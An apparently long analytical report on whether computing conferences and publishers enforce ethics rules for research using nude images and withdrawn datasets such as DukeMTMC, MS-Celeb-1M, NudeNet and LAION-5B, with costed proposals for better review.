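About 20 published papers omit the source of their dataset. This is harder to excuse, because a reviewer needs no training in ethics to ask where a dataset came from, since nobody can judge a detector's accuracy without knowing what data it was tested on. A lack of ethical expertise cannot fully explain these omissions, which suggest that some reviewers paid little attention to the data at all.

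The papers' omissions are weaker evidence of what the researchers did. A team may have encrypted its files, limited access to two people and deleted everything a year later, but not thought it worth mentioning. Many more papers reported crowdworkers' pay once NeurIPS began to ask about it, though researchers had probably been paying crowdworkers before then. Papers may similarly omit details about storage because no venue asked for them.

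If a paper uses a scraped dataset and doesn't mention consent, it is reasonable in most cases to conclude that nobody asked for it. A team that had found thousands of forum users and obtained their consent would surely have reported such an unusual effort. Where the images show paid models, the models may have consented to the original shoot, but that consent would not cover research.

The table sets out what each finding can and cannot establish about enforcement.

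| Finding | What it establishes | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| About a fifth of new datasets had no stated source | The venue published a paper with an obvious omission | Whether the images came from an abusive source |
| No paper described safeguards for labelling | No venue got the authors to describe them in the paper | Whether the team had safeguards |
| Most papers did not describe storage or deletion | The venue did not insist on an account | Whether the files were secure, or still exist |
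| More than half printed nude images | The venue published images that its reviewers could probably see | Whether anyone objected, or whether a rule covered figures |
| Five papers released their datasets | Review did not prevent these five releases | Whether reviewers knew about them, or how many others they prevented |
| No paper discussed consent | No venue got the authors to discuss it in the paper | Whether a reviewer asked, or whether the rules required an answer |

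### Papers from before and after the rules

ACM adopted its policy on human participants in 2021, the NeurIPS Code of Ethics was in force by 2023, and USENIX Security made its ethics section compulsory only in 2025. A 2015 paper containing nude photographs predates all three rules, so it is not evidence of how well reviewers apply them.

The two-page version of the review doesn't break down its results by year or venue. The only such figures are in the panel notes. According to *Responsible AI & Unlearning*, most of the papers came from the previous five years, and eight appeared in flagship venues in 2023 or later. One of the garbled abbreviations looks like CVPR and another like AAAI, a large general AI conference, but this is a guess.

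If those figures are right, the eight papers are about 5% of the total. The other 145 appeared before 2023 or at less prominent venues, so they are weak evidence of how leading conferences apply their current rules. The eight may not include any from NeurIPS, ICML or USENIX Security. The review is therefore much better evidence about computing research in general than about any of the five venues.

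The figures also don't show that researchers have become more careless. Computing conferences have grown quickly, and submissions to the main track at NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Papers on nudity detection could have become more common only because all papers did. To find out whether researchers are more careless, the team would have to compare the share of older and newer papers that printed images or left out their source.

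A closer look at the eight recent papers could change this. It would involve finding out which rules applied to each paper and then reading its reviews. NeurIPS reviews can be read, but CVPR keeps its reviews private.

Cintaqia and colleagues deliberately made the papers they reviewed harder to find because they feared that readers would use the review to locate the images. For the same reason, they did not link to the public datasets they came across. This was the right decision, since a list of papers containing nude photographs would again expose the people in them. But without knowing which papers were reviewed, other researchers cannot easily check the team's counts or trace how a venue handled a particular paper.

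### What happened after the team told IEEE and ACM

In the October 2025 version, Cintaqia and colleagues wrote that they were disclosing their findings to publishers. They named ACM and IEEE, an engineering society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences. They were also contacting the platforms that host the datasets, and they called for research repositories to remove the uncensored nude images and known abuse images.

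They did not report a reply from IEEE or ACM, and neither publisher has confirmed that it removed any images or changed its rules as a result.

The team could also file formal claims with ACM, since it has already gone through the papers by hand and could supply page references. Older papers would be harder, because their authors could object that the 2021 policy did not exist when they published. ACM could still replace a figure without deciding whether the authors had broken a rule. Replacing the figure would help the person shown more than retracting the paper would, because publishers often leave retracted papers online with a notice. Copies on preprint servers and authors' own websites would need separate requests.

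NeurIPS accepted the paper, although its argument is partly directed at venues like NeurIPS, and chose it as one of three for a panel on consent, forgetting and governance. In the panel description, *Responsible AI Research & Unlearning*, NeurIPS says that research with nude images often proceeds without consent. The other two papers were about machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

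Cintaqia and colleagues ended their paper with a call to action for publishing venues. Despite the attention, the code that NeurIPS reprinted in its handbook for the next conference, in 2026, still does not mention nude or sexual images. One year is a short time for a large conference to change its code, and the organisers may have thought the general clauses on consent and privacy were enough.

### Research on sexual images in 2026

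*AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned*, a position paper at ICML 2026, audits highly cited work on deepfakes. It finds that technical researchers almost entirely ignore sexual images made without consent and concentrate on tools that tell real media from fake. These tools help viewers who might otherwise be deceived, but they do much less for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, since the classmates may already know it is fake.

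The audit did not examine how researchers handle their data, so it cannot show whether practice has improved since the review. It does suggest a reason for what Cintaqia and colleagues found, since researchers who think mainly about an image's viewers can easily forget to ask about the person in it.

Some authors now discuss that person explicitly. In their ethics statement, Qiwei and colleagues, who cite the review, justify testing AI undressing tools by the Belmont principle of justice, arguing that the people most at risk from this abuse should benefit from the research. They publish the short prompts they used along with their computer-generated images, because anyone could write similar prompts in seconds and other researchers need them to reproduce the results.

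*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* involved images of real people. Its researchers did not share their data with third parties or print any of the generated images. They also left out raw conversations and detailed prompts that would help someone repeat the abuse. Readers can still follow the findings, which is further evidence that papers on sexual images rarely need to show the images.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) is the most useful comparison with the 153 papers because it used real adult images from the internet. The paper develops a test for whether someone has adapted an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material. Generating such material to find out would usually be illegal, so the test examines the adapted model without producing any images. Developing the test required adult sexual content.

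The paper's ethics statement contains several things that the review found missing. The researchers screened the images with a detection tool from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and removed anything it flagged as possible child abuse material. They acknowledged that the remaining adult images could include some shared without consent, and that using these could harm the victims again. They promised that when the paper was published, they would delete the adult datasets and the models they had adapted using adult content. They also called for datasets collected with consent.

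The people in the images still had not agreed to the research, so being open about the problem did not solve it. The authors argue that the work was important enough to go ahead, and protecting children is a much stronger reason than slightly improving a nudity detector. Deleting the images would at least prevent a second team from using them, but would also make the results harder to check.

These three papers do not show that the field has changed. All of them study abuse or ways to prevent it, so their authors had reason to think about victims from the start. The papers in the review were mostly about detecting nudity, which a team can treat as an ordinary image-recognition problem. It is also unclear whether any reviewer asked for these ethics statements. But the statements do give reviewers something specific to follow up. A reviewer of *Evaluation without Generation*, for example, could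 ask the authors to confirm after publication that they deleted the images.

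## Whether reviewers stop the use of withdrawn image datasets

In 2020, reviewers and chairs at NeurIPS made two teams remove a withdrawn image dataset from their papers. Other researchers probably used that dataset in several hundred papers that year.

Withdrawn datasets are a clearer test of reviewing than the nude photographs in the 153-paper review, because authors usually name the data they used and anyone can look up when its creators took it down. The test is imperfect because few venues had a rule on withdrawn data in 2020 and many copies of the datasets have new names.

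### ImageNet and Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane found voyeuristic and pornographic pictures in ImageNet. Their audit also covered Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million small pictures. Its creators had written that 23% of the pictures had people in them, which is about 18 million. Prabhu and Birhane counted none of these as consensual, and they found racist slurs among the labels.

After the press reported on a preprint of the audit in 2020, the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset. They thought the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove the offensive ones, so they asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six such cases.

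ImageNet's creators repaired their dataset instead. They removed over 600,000 pictures in 2019, after earlier critics objected to the labels on pictures of people, and in 2021 they blurred the faces of people who appeared incidentally. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), credits the audit with inspiring the blurring. Older copies of ImageNet that contain the removed pictures still circulate, and it is unclear whether a rule on withdrawn datasets covers those copies.

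### Use of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after 2019

DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video of students on Duke University's campus. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 supposed celebrities, some of whom were private individuals. Their creators took both down between April and June 2019 (accounts differ on the month), after an investigation by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and reports in the Financial Times.

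*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines 946 papers that cited these two datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a derivative of any of the three. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a standard face recognition test that its creators never withdrew, so its continued use breaks no rule on withdrawn data. For the other two, the sample covers about a fifth of the papers that cited them or their derivatives.

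| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers the team read | 275 | 276 |
| Papers read that used the data | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Derived datasets still online with the original pictures | 2 | 5 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on the data | None found | 20 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The true figures are probably higher, since the team kept finding derivatives that were not on its list. Some of these papers may have been nearly finished when the datasets were withdrawn, but their authors had at least six months to notice.

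In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown. Some appeared at leading conferences, including CVPR.

These counts show that withdrawal did little to stop researchers from using the data. They are weaker evidence that reviewers failed to enforce a rule. NeurIPS first wrote its ethics guidelines in 2021 and CVPR adapted its own from them, so CVPR reviewers in 2020 probably had no rule to apply.

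Nobody seems to have repeated the count on that scale since the rules came in. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls it "not uncommon" for peer-reviewed papers to use withdrawn datasets, but relies partly on the case studies by Luccioni, Corry and colleagues. One recent example is *How Private is Private?* (2026), which compares ways of disguising faces. It uses a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft deleted, and MegaFace, a collection of Flickr photographs that its creators have stopped distributing. The paper acknowledges that nobody in its source datasets gave individual consent, but it understates the objections to MS-Celeb-1M by saying only that the dataset "has drawn community scrutiny".

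### How a dataset survives its withdrawal

Taking down a web page does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. Less than two months after Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data.

Other researchers had also built new datasets from the old ones. One team cropped images of pedestrians from the DukeMTMC video to make DukeMTMC-ReID, a test of whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras. This version became much more popular than the original and stayed online after the original was withdrawn. At least 116 of the 135 papers in the blog post used a derived dataset. Researchers had also removed mislabelled pictures from MS-Celeb-1M and shared the cleaner versions under names such as MS1MV2, which a reviewer might not connect with Microsoft.

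Copies of the withdrawn datasets circulated without the warnings. Microsoft's licence had banned redistribution, but the licence disappeared along with the official page. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over", and a creator of DukeMTMC apologised in a student newspaper for breaking the review board's requirements. Neither dataset's own site carried the explanation. Of the six datasets that Luccioni, Corry and colleagues examined, only Tiny Images came with a request to stop using it.

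Trained models are even harder to trace. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 of them under licences that allow commercial use, although Microsoft had permitted only non-commercial research. Someone who downloads one of these models never sees the photographs and may not know where they came from. Regulators have sometimes gone further than conferences do. In a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo company Ever had to delete both its customers' pictures and the models it had trained on them.

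Datasets also stay in use because researchers habitually compare their methods on the same data. Each new paper that reports results on DukeMTMC gives the next team a reason to use it too.

### Two papers at NeurIPS in 2020

*Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020), a paper on recognising people across cameras, was defended with this argument when NeurIPS questioned its use of DukeMTMC. The case is unusually well documented because NeurIPS published the reviews and the meta-review, in which the area chair explains the decision.

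One of the four reviewers tried to download the dataset, found the link didn't work, and realised that Duke had taken it down a year earlier. Another reviewer wrote, "I wasn't aware of it before". In their reply, the authors kept citing results on the Duke data and pointed out that papers at CVPR that year had used it too.

Ethics reviewers then examined the paper. They thought it unlikely that all the students knew about the recording, and doubted that students could meaningfully object to surveillance by their own university. The ethics panel concluded that no accepted NeurIPS paper should use the dataset. One reviewer estimated that about 80% of the paper's experiments relied on it.

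The area chair still considered rejection unfair, because the takedown was fairly recent and the CVPR papers made a comparison necessary. NeurIPS accepted the paper on the condition that the authors remove every result on DukeMTMC, state that the dataset had been taken down and should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. The program chairs checked the final version before they confirmed the acceptance.

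NeurIPS set the same conditions for *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020), and its authors met them too. All four reviewers liked the paper, and the area chair mentions no objection from them to the data. The concern came from an ethics review late in the process. Both decisions quote some of the same comments on DukeMTMC, so the organisers seem to have applied one assessment to both papers, perhaps after looking for other papers like the first.

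Both teams managed without the dataset, which weakens the claim that they needed it for a fair comparison. The reviewers acted even though NeurIPS had no written guidelines at the time.

But detection depended on luck. Apparently only one of the eight reviewers noticed the problem unprompted, and that reviewer found out from a broken link. DukeMTMC-ReID was still online, and a working link to it might not have raised suspicion.

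### NudeNet

NudeNet is a different kind of test, because nobody had withdrawn it when most researchers used it.

Using image-matching software and manual review, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 known or suspected harmful images of minors there, or about one in every thousand. Some showed sexual acts involving children and teenagers, and the identified victims included Canadian and American survivors.

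If the 50 academic projects the Centre looked at closely were typical, about 65 of the 250 works it linked to NudeNet used the images themselves. But the Centre calls its review non-exhaustive and does not explain how it chose the 50.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349* dates the case to 24 October 2025 and records that the dataset was removed after notification. The Centre's statement mentions only the removal of the identified images, so it is unclear what happened to the rest of the collection. Removal does not affect copies on researchers' own machines, and anyone who still has the full dataset may possess illegal images.

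Nobody had issued a warning about abuse images before October 2025, so papers published earlier do not show that reviewers ignored one. A researcher who looked through 100 random NudeNet pictures would have had about a 10% chance of opening one of the 680, and even then might have mistaken a teenager for an adult. Reviewers still had good reason to ask about consent, because the pictures came from social media, image-hosting sites and pornographic websites.

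### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links from which researchers download the images themselves. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the list, according to CKPG Today's *'Slap in the face'* (2023). Outside checks confirmed over a thousand of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down that month.

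LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which builds a new dataset from Re-LAION-5B, describes the cleaning. LAION and its partners compared the original dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of illegal images and web addresses, and removed 2,236 links without opening the pictures, leaving about 5.5 billion links with captions. This method finds only material that somebody has already identified, and it does not remove ordinary photographs of people who never agreed to be included.

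Models trained on the original LAION-5B are still in use. Hong and colleagues note that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of it, and that researchers have got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near-copies of training images. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) describes a smaller model, PLIP, whose developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorously filtering them for abuse material. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers widely use a subset called LAION-Aesthetics to train image generators.

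A reviewer who reads "we used LAION" in a paper therefore needs to ask which version the authors used and when they downloaded it.

### What a reviewer could have known

It would be unfair to judge a reviewer by facts that came out after she submitted her review. The table shows separately what she would probably have learned from the paper and what a quick search would have added.

| Data named in the paper | What the paper would show | What a search would show |
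|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC or DukeMTMC-ReID | A familiar benchmark, perhaps with a dead link | From June 2019, press reports of the takedown and a creator's apology |
| MS1MV2 or MS1MV3 | A name that does not mention Microsoft or celebrities | That the pictures come from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft removed in 2019 |
| Tiny Images | A familiar benchmark | From 2020, the creators' request to stop using it |
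| NudeNet | Real nude images from the internet | Nothing about known abuse images until October 2025 |
| LAION-5B | A very large scraped dataset | From December 2023, reports of abuse images; from August 2024, a cleaned version |

For the first three rows, a few minutes of searching would have shown that the dataset had been withdrawn. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, for example, covered both the Duke and Microsoft datasets at the time. But a reviewer will search only if she suspects a problem, and she has little reason to suspect a benchmark that appears in dozens of respectable papers. The papers' authors are mainly responsible, because they chose the data and had months to look it up.

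*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) used LAION data before it was known to contain abuse images. The paper added a note explaining this and chose another dataset, COYO-700M, for further work, "confident in its integrity". The note is a good example of an honest correction, but the confidence seems premature. COYO-700M is also a huge collection scraped from the web, and the absence of reported problems does not show that anyone has checked it.

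### Whether venues check for withdrawn data

In 2022 NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets so that authors and reviewers could check a paper's data against it, as its ethics review chairs reported that year. Its 2023 reviewer guidelines named DukeMTMC-ReID, which is derived from DukeMTMC, as a dataset that submissions should not use. Naming the derived version was sensible because most researchers used that one.

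A list of withdrawn datasets helps only if someone checks submissions against it. The automated checks in the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets apply only to new datasets, and NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) does not mention checking reused datasets against the list. None of the other venues described here appears to do this automatically either. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that CVPR and another vision conference caution against using withdrawn data, but authors and reviewers still have to do the checking themselves.

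Software that searched for dataset names would also miss some cases. Peng and colleagues could not identify the dataset in 42 of 446 citations, and only six of the 60 papers they sampled gave a web address or other means of access.

The NeurIPS clause is harder to apply to derived datasets, because it covers data "taken down by the original author". The people who made MS1MV2 never took it down, so an author could argue that the clause does not apply. A reviewer could answer that the photographs are the same ones Microsoft removed, and this seems the better reading. But applying that reading to every derived dataset would also rule out CIFAR-10, one of the most common benchmarks in machine learning, because its pictures come from Tiny Images, which was withdrawn. CIFAR-10 shows only animals and vehicles, so the reasons for that withdrawal hardly apply to it. Reviewers would do better to ask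 why the creators withdrew the original and whether the derived version still has that problem.

There seems to be no public case of a computing conference rejecting a paper only because it used a withdrawn image dataset. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, possibly including one for this reason, but the published figures do not give the reasons. The two conditional acceptances are the clearest corrections on record.

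Journals in other fields have retracted papers because of their data. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes medical prediction models built on data of doubtful origin, and three papers that Scientific Reports retracted because of such data. In those cases the data made the results unreliable. But a face recognition paper can report accurate results on photographs that nobody should have collected, so an editor who checks only whether the findings are sound has no reason to retract it.

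### Using withdrawn data for audits

NeurIPS allows authors to use withdrawn datasets for "audit or critical assessment", and there is a good argument for this exception. Models trained on a dataset can stay in use for years after its creators take it down. If nobody may examine the data, it is impossible to find out what those models learned from it, and a company could escape scrutiny by deleting an embarrassing dataset. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues add that withdrawn datasets can serve as legal evidence and historical records. They suggest keeping the datasets in restricted storage, with published rules on who may access them.

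*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports one such audit, comparing MS1MV3, another descendant of MS-Celeb-1M, with WebFace42M, a large dataset for training face recognition software. The audit, which required the withdrawn images, flagged about 82,800 of the roughly 93,400 people in MS1MV3 as also appearing in WebFace42M. If software is trained on one dataset and tested on the other, most of the people in the test were therefore also in its training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

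The exception could also become an excuse, since almost any experiment assesses something. One test is whether the study needs that particular dataset. The overlap audit did, but the two NeurIPS papers could have used other data in place of DukeMTMC. *How Private is Private?* is a closer case, because it supports privacy research but tests methods for disguising faces, not the datasets themselves. A reviewer could reasonably ask its authors to repeat the comparison without the withdrawn pictures.

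Even a justified audit requires somebody to keep the photographs, and the people in them have no more control over that copy than over the others. Auditors therefore need the same precautions on access, printing and deletion as anyone else who holds such pictures. The exception for audits should not extend to images of child abuse. The cleaning of LAION-5B showed that known material of this kind can be removed without anyone opening the pictures.

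## Ways to improve enforcement, and what they cost

One NeurIPS reviewer discovered only through a broken link that Duke had withdrawn its surveillance dataset. Researchers have proposed many ways to make such discoveries depend less on luck. Few have been tried, and most would take time from the volunteers who already run peer review.

### Ethics advice before the research starts

Conferences judge a paper after its authors have collected their images. Cranor and colleagues suggest that a conference or professional society recruit experts whom authors can consult earlier, as some universities have done. Hantke and colleagues want the security conferences to share a body whose work would include advising on difficult studies at the design stage.

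One such service for security researchers closed because few people used it, and at least four of the senior researchers in the Hantke study thought ethics committees lacked the capacity to advise on ideas as well as papers. The detector team in the worked case would probably not have used a voluntary service, because it considered its pictures public.

Universities could make ethics review compulsory. Prabhu and Birhane called for mandatory review boards for large image datasets in 2020. After finding child abuse images in the NudeNet dataset, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommended that boards ask where a project's data comes from and require reasonable steps to keep such material out. Boards can ask which websites the pictures came from even if they lack technical knowledge, as they often do. Universities would do most of the extra work, because they would have to review studies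 that they now exempt.

Arya and colleagues propose that researchers work through a set of questions before they collect any nude images. This takes almost no time or money, but nobody checks the answers.

### A data trust for nude images

Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust that would hold nude and sexual images for research with the consent of the people shown. Those people would also help govern the trust. It would remove the best excuse for scraping, that researchers have no other source of realistic pictures.

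Contributors would need more than a consent form signed once. *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024) describes VALID, a system their laboratory at Monash University built to manage machine-learning datasets. The laboratory holds that technology meant to prevent child exploitation should not rely on exploitative data practices. Rolan and Lewis want consent to be free from coercion, given before use, informed by a two-way exchange, specific to a purpose, and revocable. Under such terms, a contributor to the trust could allow academic tests of a detector, refuse commercial training, and later change either decision. VALID is the nearest working parallel, but it does not show that enough adults would contribute nude pictures.

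Newswav's *There might be something fundamentally wrong with many AI systems, scientists say* reports on a dataset of 10,318 ordinary pictures of 1,981 people, all of whom could give informed consent. Its creators found it more expensive and complicated to build than similar datasets. At its rate of about five pictures per person, a trust would need some 1,900 contributors to match the detector team's 10,000 photographs and more than 130,000 to match NudeNet. A shared test set therefore seems realistic, but a training set of NudeNet's size does not.

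Companies may already sell something similar. *Sensitive Images and Videos*, a data marketplace listing, offers training data for nudity detection that the seller says it collected "with fair compensation and full consent". A buyer should ask to see the consent terms before relying on that claim.

A trust would also be an obvious target for thieves, and a contributor who withdrew could not recall copies that researchers had already downloaded. The trust could avoid most of this by keeping the images on its own servers and running researchers' detectors there. Researchers would then find it harder to see why a detector failed, but that seems acceptable if it keeps the images from circulating.

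### Specific questions at submission

In their talk, McDonald and colleagues gave five recommendations for work with nude images, which came from the project that Arya and colleagues presented in 2024. A conference could turn each recommendation into a question for authors. The questions in the last column are suggestions.

| Recommendation | Reason in the talk | Possible question for authors |
|---|---|---|
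| Acknowledge the potential for harm | Readers should know that the data is sensitive | Does your work use real nude or sexual images, and where did you get them? |
| Print no examples | They are usually unnecessary, and drawings or descriptions can replace them | Does any figure, supplement or preprint contain such an image? |
| Do not redistribute the dataset | This distributes intimate content without consent | Who outside the team has received the images or will receive them? |
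| Establish and disclose how you handle the data | Papers should cover storage, deletion and access | Where are the images, who can open them, and when will you delete them? |
| Consider whether the work is necessary | Some of it was not, since pretrained classifiers exist | Why would an existing detector not do? |

None of the five includes obtaining consent, because McDonald and colleagues saw no better source than scraping at the time. Conferences should therefore add a question on whether the people shown agreed to this use of their images, for teams that reuse a dataset as well as those that create one.

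Current review forms are less specific. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reproduces one that lists consent, surveillance and data storage as examples of privacy concerns. The ICML form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* lists only personally identifiable information. Reviewers fill in both forms, although the submitting authors are the ones who know the facts.

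Some authors already supply most of these facts unprompted. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies AI-made nude images of real people on the forum 4chan. Its researchers shared the data with nobody outside the team and warned team members about the explicit content. They justify the collection by saying that anyone could open the pages without logging in. This explains where the images came from but doesn't address consent, so a form needs separate questions about source and consent.

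The questions would take little time. At ten seconds per submission, a first question about nude images would have taken about 60 hours in total across the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS 2025. Only authors who answered "yes" would have seen the remaining questions, whereas a compulsory ethics section takes up everyone's time. Conferences would probably get better answers on storage than on consent, since the NeurIPS checklist greatly increased disclosure of pay but hardly affected disclosure of IRB review.

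ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* reject an ethics checklist because it would give authors the false impression that research is ethical once they have ticked every box. This is a good argument against tick boxes, but a weaker one against questions that require a factual answer, such as the name of a website or a deletion date, because a reviewer can check the answer against the paper. Authors could lie, but chairs can act on a false statement more easily than on an omission.

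The fifth recommendation is the most open to dispute. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested an existing nudity detector on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to recognise, and the detector's overall accuracy was only 68% to 73%. Researchers therefore have good reason to build a better one. But they can do so without each team scraping its own collection, and a team can say in a sentence which failure it hopes to fix.

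### Language models as checklist assistants

Authors often fill in checklists carelessly, and reviewers have little time to check them. A language model could compare the answers with the paper. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) was an early test of this, using 15 papers from NeurIPS 2022. The researchers picked ten at random and added five by hand because too few of the ten involved crowdsourcing or human subjects, where ethics questions matter most.

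*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial at NeurIPS 2024. Authors volunteered 234 submissions before the deadline. For each checklist question, GPT-4 received the author's answer and justification, along with the text of the paper, and returned comments and a score that only the authors saw.

About 70% of the authors who completed the surveys found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist, but only 63 people completed both surveys. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. In one case the assistant treated a discussion of "interpretability" as evidence that the study involved human subjects. Every author received suggestions to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, so an author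 with a serious problem could easily have overlooked it among the minor ones.

When Goldberg and colleagues ran the assistant several times on the same papers, its scores were reasonably stable for every question except whether the research conforms to the Code of Ethics. On that question, scores varied about as much between runs on one paper as between different papers. The assistant also read only text, so it would have missed the detector team's six photographs.

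Current models are far better than GPT-4 and can read figures, so these error rates are out of date. Goldberg and colleagues found a second weakness that will be harder to fix. Authors could make the assistant more lenient by having AI rewrite their justifications, without changing the research. Even a perfect reader can't tell from the paper whether a team deleted its files.

Later work also gives reasons to keep people in charge. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of having language models judge papers submitted to ICLR, and warns against letting any of them accept or reject papers on its own. When the researchers defined acceptance by reviewers' scores, none of the methods was more accurate than rejecting every paper. The study concerns quality, but ethical judgements are unlikely to be easier. NeurIPS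 also ran an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models.

The most promising use of a model is to quote the sentence that gives the source of a paper's images, or report that it found none. An author or chair could check this in a minute. The conference should run the model on its own machines, as *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* did for its analysis, so that nude photographs in a paper do not go to an outside company.

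### Keyword searches and random checks

Ethics reviewers normally see only flagged papers. One researcher in the Hantke study suggested that committees also read a random sample of the rest. Hantke and colleagues recommend considering this when a committee cannot read every paper, but they do not report a trial of it. NeurIPS organisers have used keyword searches, which turned up problems that no reviewer had flagged.

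A random check of 2% of the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 would cover about 432 papers. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, so the check would need 87 more reviewers, an increase of about 14% on the 641 it had that year. ACL plans for an average of 2.5 papers per ethics reviewer, and at that load the check would need 173 reviewers. If each review took two hours, the check would take about 860 hours in total.

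If 1% of papers hid a serious problem, the conference would have about 216 such papers. Checking the sample would take a lot of work, but it would probably contain about four of them, and more than 200 would remain unnoticed.

Organisers would find more problems by searching for papers with images of people, for example with terms such as "nude", "pornographic", "face recognition" and the names of withdrawn datasets. The table compares the two methods for the same amount of reading, assuming that 10% of the papers a search selects have a serious problem. Both percentages are made up for the comparison.

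| | Random sample | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 432 | 432 |
| Ethics reviewers, at five papers each | 87 | 87 |
| Assumed share with a serious problem | 1% | 10% |
| Problems in the papers read | About 4 | About 43 |
| Can it show how many problems reviewers miss overall? | Roughly | No |

Someone would also have to sort the search results before the ethics reviewers read them. McDonald and colleagues' early searches of the published literature returned about 13 results for every paper in their group's final review. At that rate, organisers would have to dismiss about 5,350 irrelevant results to find 432 papers, which would take roughly 90 to 180 hours at a minute or two each. Under these assumptions, the search would still find far more problems per hour of work than the random sample.

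A conference that wants to protect people in photographs should start with the keyword search. An occasional random check is still worth doing, because the search finds only the kinds of problems its designers thought of. The check would give a rough estimate of how common problems are. If the ethics reviewers found four problems in 432 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.4%, or about 50 to 500 papers across the conference. They would also miss some problems, but NeurIPS would still learn more about what reviewers overlook.

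### Training reviewers

Training ordinary reviewers would address the problem where it starts, because they decide which papers to flag. The 20 researchers in the Hantke study rated the idea 4.10 out of 5 on average, but the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility. Several worried that reviewers who don't care about ethics would click through the material as fast as possible.

Briefing every reviewer would also take more time than it seems. NeurIPS had 20,518 main-track reviewers in 2025, according to its program chairs, so a 15-minute briefing would have taken about 5,100 hours in total, roughly six times as long as the random check. Conferences could reduce this by accepting training that a reviewer had completed elsewhere that year, as one junior researcher suggested. They could also brief only the reviewers who receive papers with images of people.

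A short briefing could, like ACL's guidance, give examples of good and bad ethics reviews and explain which flags waste time. ACL complains that most flagged papers still arrive without a useful reason for the flag. It also says that inadequate consent doesn't by itself justify a full ethics review, because the reviewer has already found the problem and can raise it with the authors. That advice would need care at a conference with many image papers. If the problem involves an intimate photograph, the reviewer should also tell the chairs, since the authors may ignore her.

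Requiring reviewers to explain why they flagged a paper would take less effort than training them. The researchers who took part in the Hantke study strongly preferred free text to fixed categories for describing concerns, and most supported making the ethics fields compulsory as long as reviewers could answer that they had no concerns.

### One ethics committee for several conferences

If one conference rejects a paper on ethical grounds, the team can submit it to another. Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate the idea of a single ethics committee that would apply the same standards at the four leading security conferences. They gave it an average of 4.00, and rated adding outside experts such as philosophers and lawyers to ethics committees higher, at 4.60.

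Conferences on language technology already share some of this work. ACL Rolling Review has ethics chairs who handle flagged papers and supervise the ethics reviewers, and each conference also appoints its own chairs. A separate standing committee gives guidance. Its nine members serve for three or five years, so they can pass on what they learn. About 4% of submissions get a full ethics review. This takes a good deal of administration. ACL advises conferences to set aside two to three weeks for ethics review, and the chairs still track papers in a shared spreadsheet.

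A joint ethics committee would be harder to set up for the four security conferences, which have different organisers, than for ACL's conferences, which belong to one association. It is unclear who would pay for the committee or be responsible for its mistakes. If it wrongly approved or refused a paper, the mistake would apply at every conference. Some interviewees preferred a compromise in which a joint body writes the policy and each conference decides its own cases. This would probably give most of the benefit to authors, who complain about rules that change from year to year, but two conferences could still reach different decisions on the same dataset.

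Hantke and colleagues have started a public wiki where researchers can compare and discuss policies. This is a modest first step, but it doesn't require the conferences to agree with each other.

### Removing images after publication

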